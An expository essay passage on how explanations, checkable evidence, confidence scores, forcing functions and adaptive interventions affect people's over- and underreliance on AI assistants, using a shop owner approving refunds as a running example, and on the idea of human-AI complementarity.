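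A simple calculation shows how this is possible. Suppose an assistant is right in 80% of the cases where the owner disagrees with it, and an explanation makes the owner follow it 5 percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong. The share of appropriate decisions rises by 4 points from the cases where the assistant is right and falls by 1 point from those where it is wrong. The score therefore rises by 3 points, although the owner is no better at recognising errors. If the assistant were wrong in most disagreements, the same explanation would lower the score.

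Evidence people can check may affect their reliance differently from an explanation. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used an AI system's explanations more reported relying on it more, while those who used the underlying evidence more reported relying on it less. These are correlations, and sceptical people may simply be more likely to look at the evidence. But when the shop's owner reviews a proposed refund, a copy of the order is more useful than a paragraph on why the refund is correct, because the owner can use the order to spot a wrong amount.

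The assistant could also display its confidence in each refund. Zhang and colleagues found in 2020 that confidence scores can bring people's trust into line with a system's accuracy, but concluded, in a passage quoted by He and colleagues, that this "alone is not sufficient to improve AI-assisted decision making". People also have to know something that the AI doesn't. If the assistant is unsure about a refund but the owner can't work out the right amount either, the warning doesn't help much. Rabanser and colleagues' tests also showed that many models' confidence ratings don't indicate which tasks they got wrong.

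### Slowing people down, or adapting to them

Another approach is to make people think before they accept an answer, for example by making them wait. Designers call these cognitive forcing functions. According to *Does More Advice Help?*, they reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. People accept fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so they may have become more cautious without getting better at telling the two apart.

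Srinivasan and Thomason tried to avoid this by using such measures only when people needed them. The AI gave reasons for its answer when a participant's trust was low, and reasons the answer might be wrong when trust was high. They tested this with doctors making diagnoses and with other people answering science questions. In the best case, inappropriate reliance fell by 38% and decisions became 20% more accurate. Forcing people to pause reduced overreliance when trust was high but didn't reduce underreliance when trust was low.

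These results are more encouraging than those for explanations in general, and the approach also worked when a real language model replaced the simulated AI. But each condition had only 20 doctors or 30 other participants, and "up to 38%" describes only the largest effect. Participants also had to report their trust after every question. The researchers couldn't infer trust from people's behaviour accurately enough to tell when it was very high or very low.

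The participants also learned the right answer after every question, so they could use that feedback to adjust their trust. A shop owner may never hear about an overpayment, so the owner's trust could be very high after 200 refunds without a complaint. An assistant that then gave reasons why its next refund might be wrong would help the owner. But a developer who earns a fee for every refund would have a reason to build only the other half of the method, which reassures users when their trust is low.

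### When people and AI do better together

A common reason for keeping a person involved is that the person and the AI will catch each other's mistakes. Researchers call it complementarity when the two together make fewer errors than either would alone. A person who does better with the AI than without it falls short of this standard if the AI would have done even better by itself.

In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The experiments predate current assistants, but Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, still describe complementarity, where the combination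 outperforms both, as difficult to achieve in practice.

A good assistant makes this difficult. Take again the assistant that gets 99% of refunds right and the owner who gets 95% right, with unrelated mistakes. Out of 10,000 refunds, there will be 95 that only the owner gets right and 495 that only the assistant gets right. If the owner overrules the assistant in half of the 95 cases, the owner corrects about 48 errors. But if the owner also overrules it in more than about 48 of the 495, the shop makes more errors than if it had left every refund to the assistant. Overruling therefore helps only if the owner rejects fewer than about one in ten of the assistant's correct amounts when the two disagree. The doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's study rejected 40% of correct diagnoses even when their trust wasn't low.

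The owner can still add a lot by specialising. In the earlier example of 100 disagreements, an owner who overruled the assistant only when a customer had phoned got 80 refunds right, compared with 60 for the assistant alone. This works because the phone calls give the owner information that the assistant lacks, and the owner can recognise that it is relevant.

Ferrario and colleagues argue that past complementarity should count as evidence of reliability. They apply computational reliabilism to the person and the AI together. If a doctor and an AI system have repeatedly done better together than either would alone, a patient has some reason to accept their joint diagnosis. Like any other indicator of reliability, this record has to be weighed with other evidence, such as whether the results hold up after an update.

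Ferrario and colleagues list several problems with complementarity that show why it can't be enough. It compares the team only with its members, so a careless owner and a poor assistant could achieve it by doing slightly better together than either does alone, while still doing badly. It can also hide worse results for some groups of people. Nobody can observe it at the moment of decision, because measuring it requires knowing the right answers. It also ignores the time and effort that collaboration takes, so Ferrario and colleagues want researchers to report both and aim for "efficient complementarity".

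Complementarity isn't necessary for reliability either. If the assistant alone gets 0.4% of refunds wrong and the owner's changes raise this to 0.5%, the two together fail the test for complementarity but may still be reliable enough for ordinary refunds. The joint error rate matters more to a customer waiting for a refund than how it compares with the assistant's. The owner needs that comparison to decide whether checking is worth the trouble.

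Ferrario and colleagues are right that the evidence concerns the whole arrangement, including how the person consults the AI. If the owner goes on holiday and asks a clerk to approve the refunds, the checks may change even though the assistant hasn't. A record that the owner built by comparing ten refunds a day with the orders is weak evidence about a clerk who approves fifty in a row.
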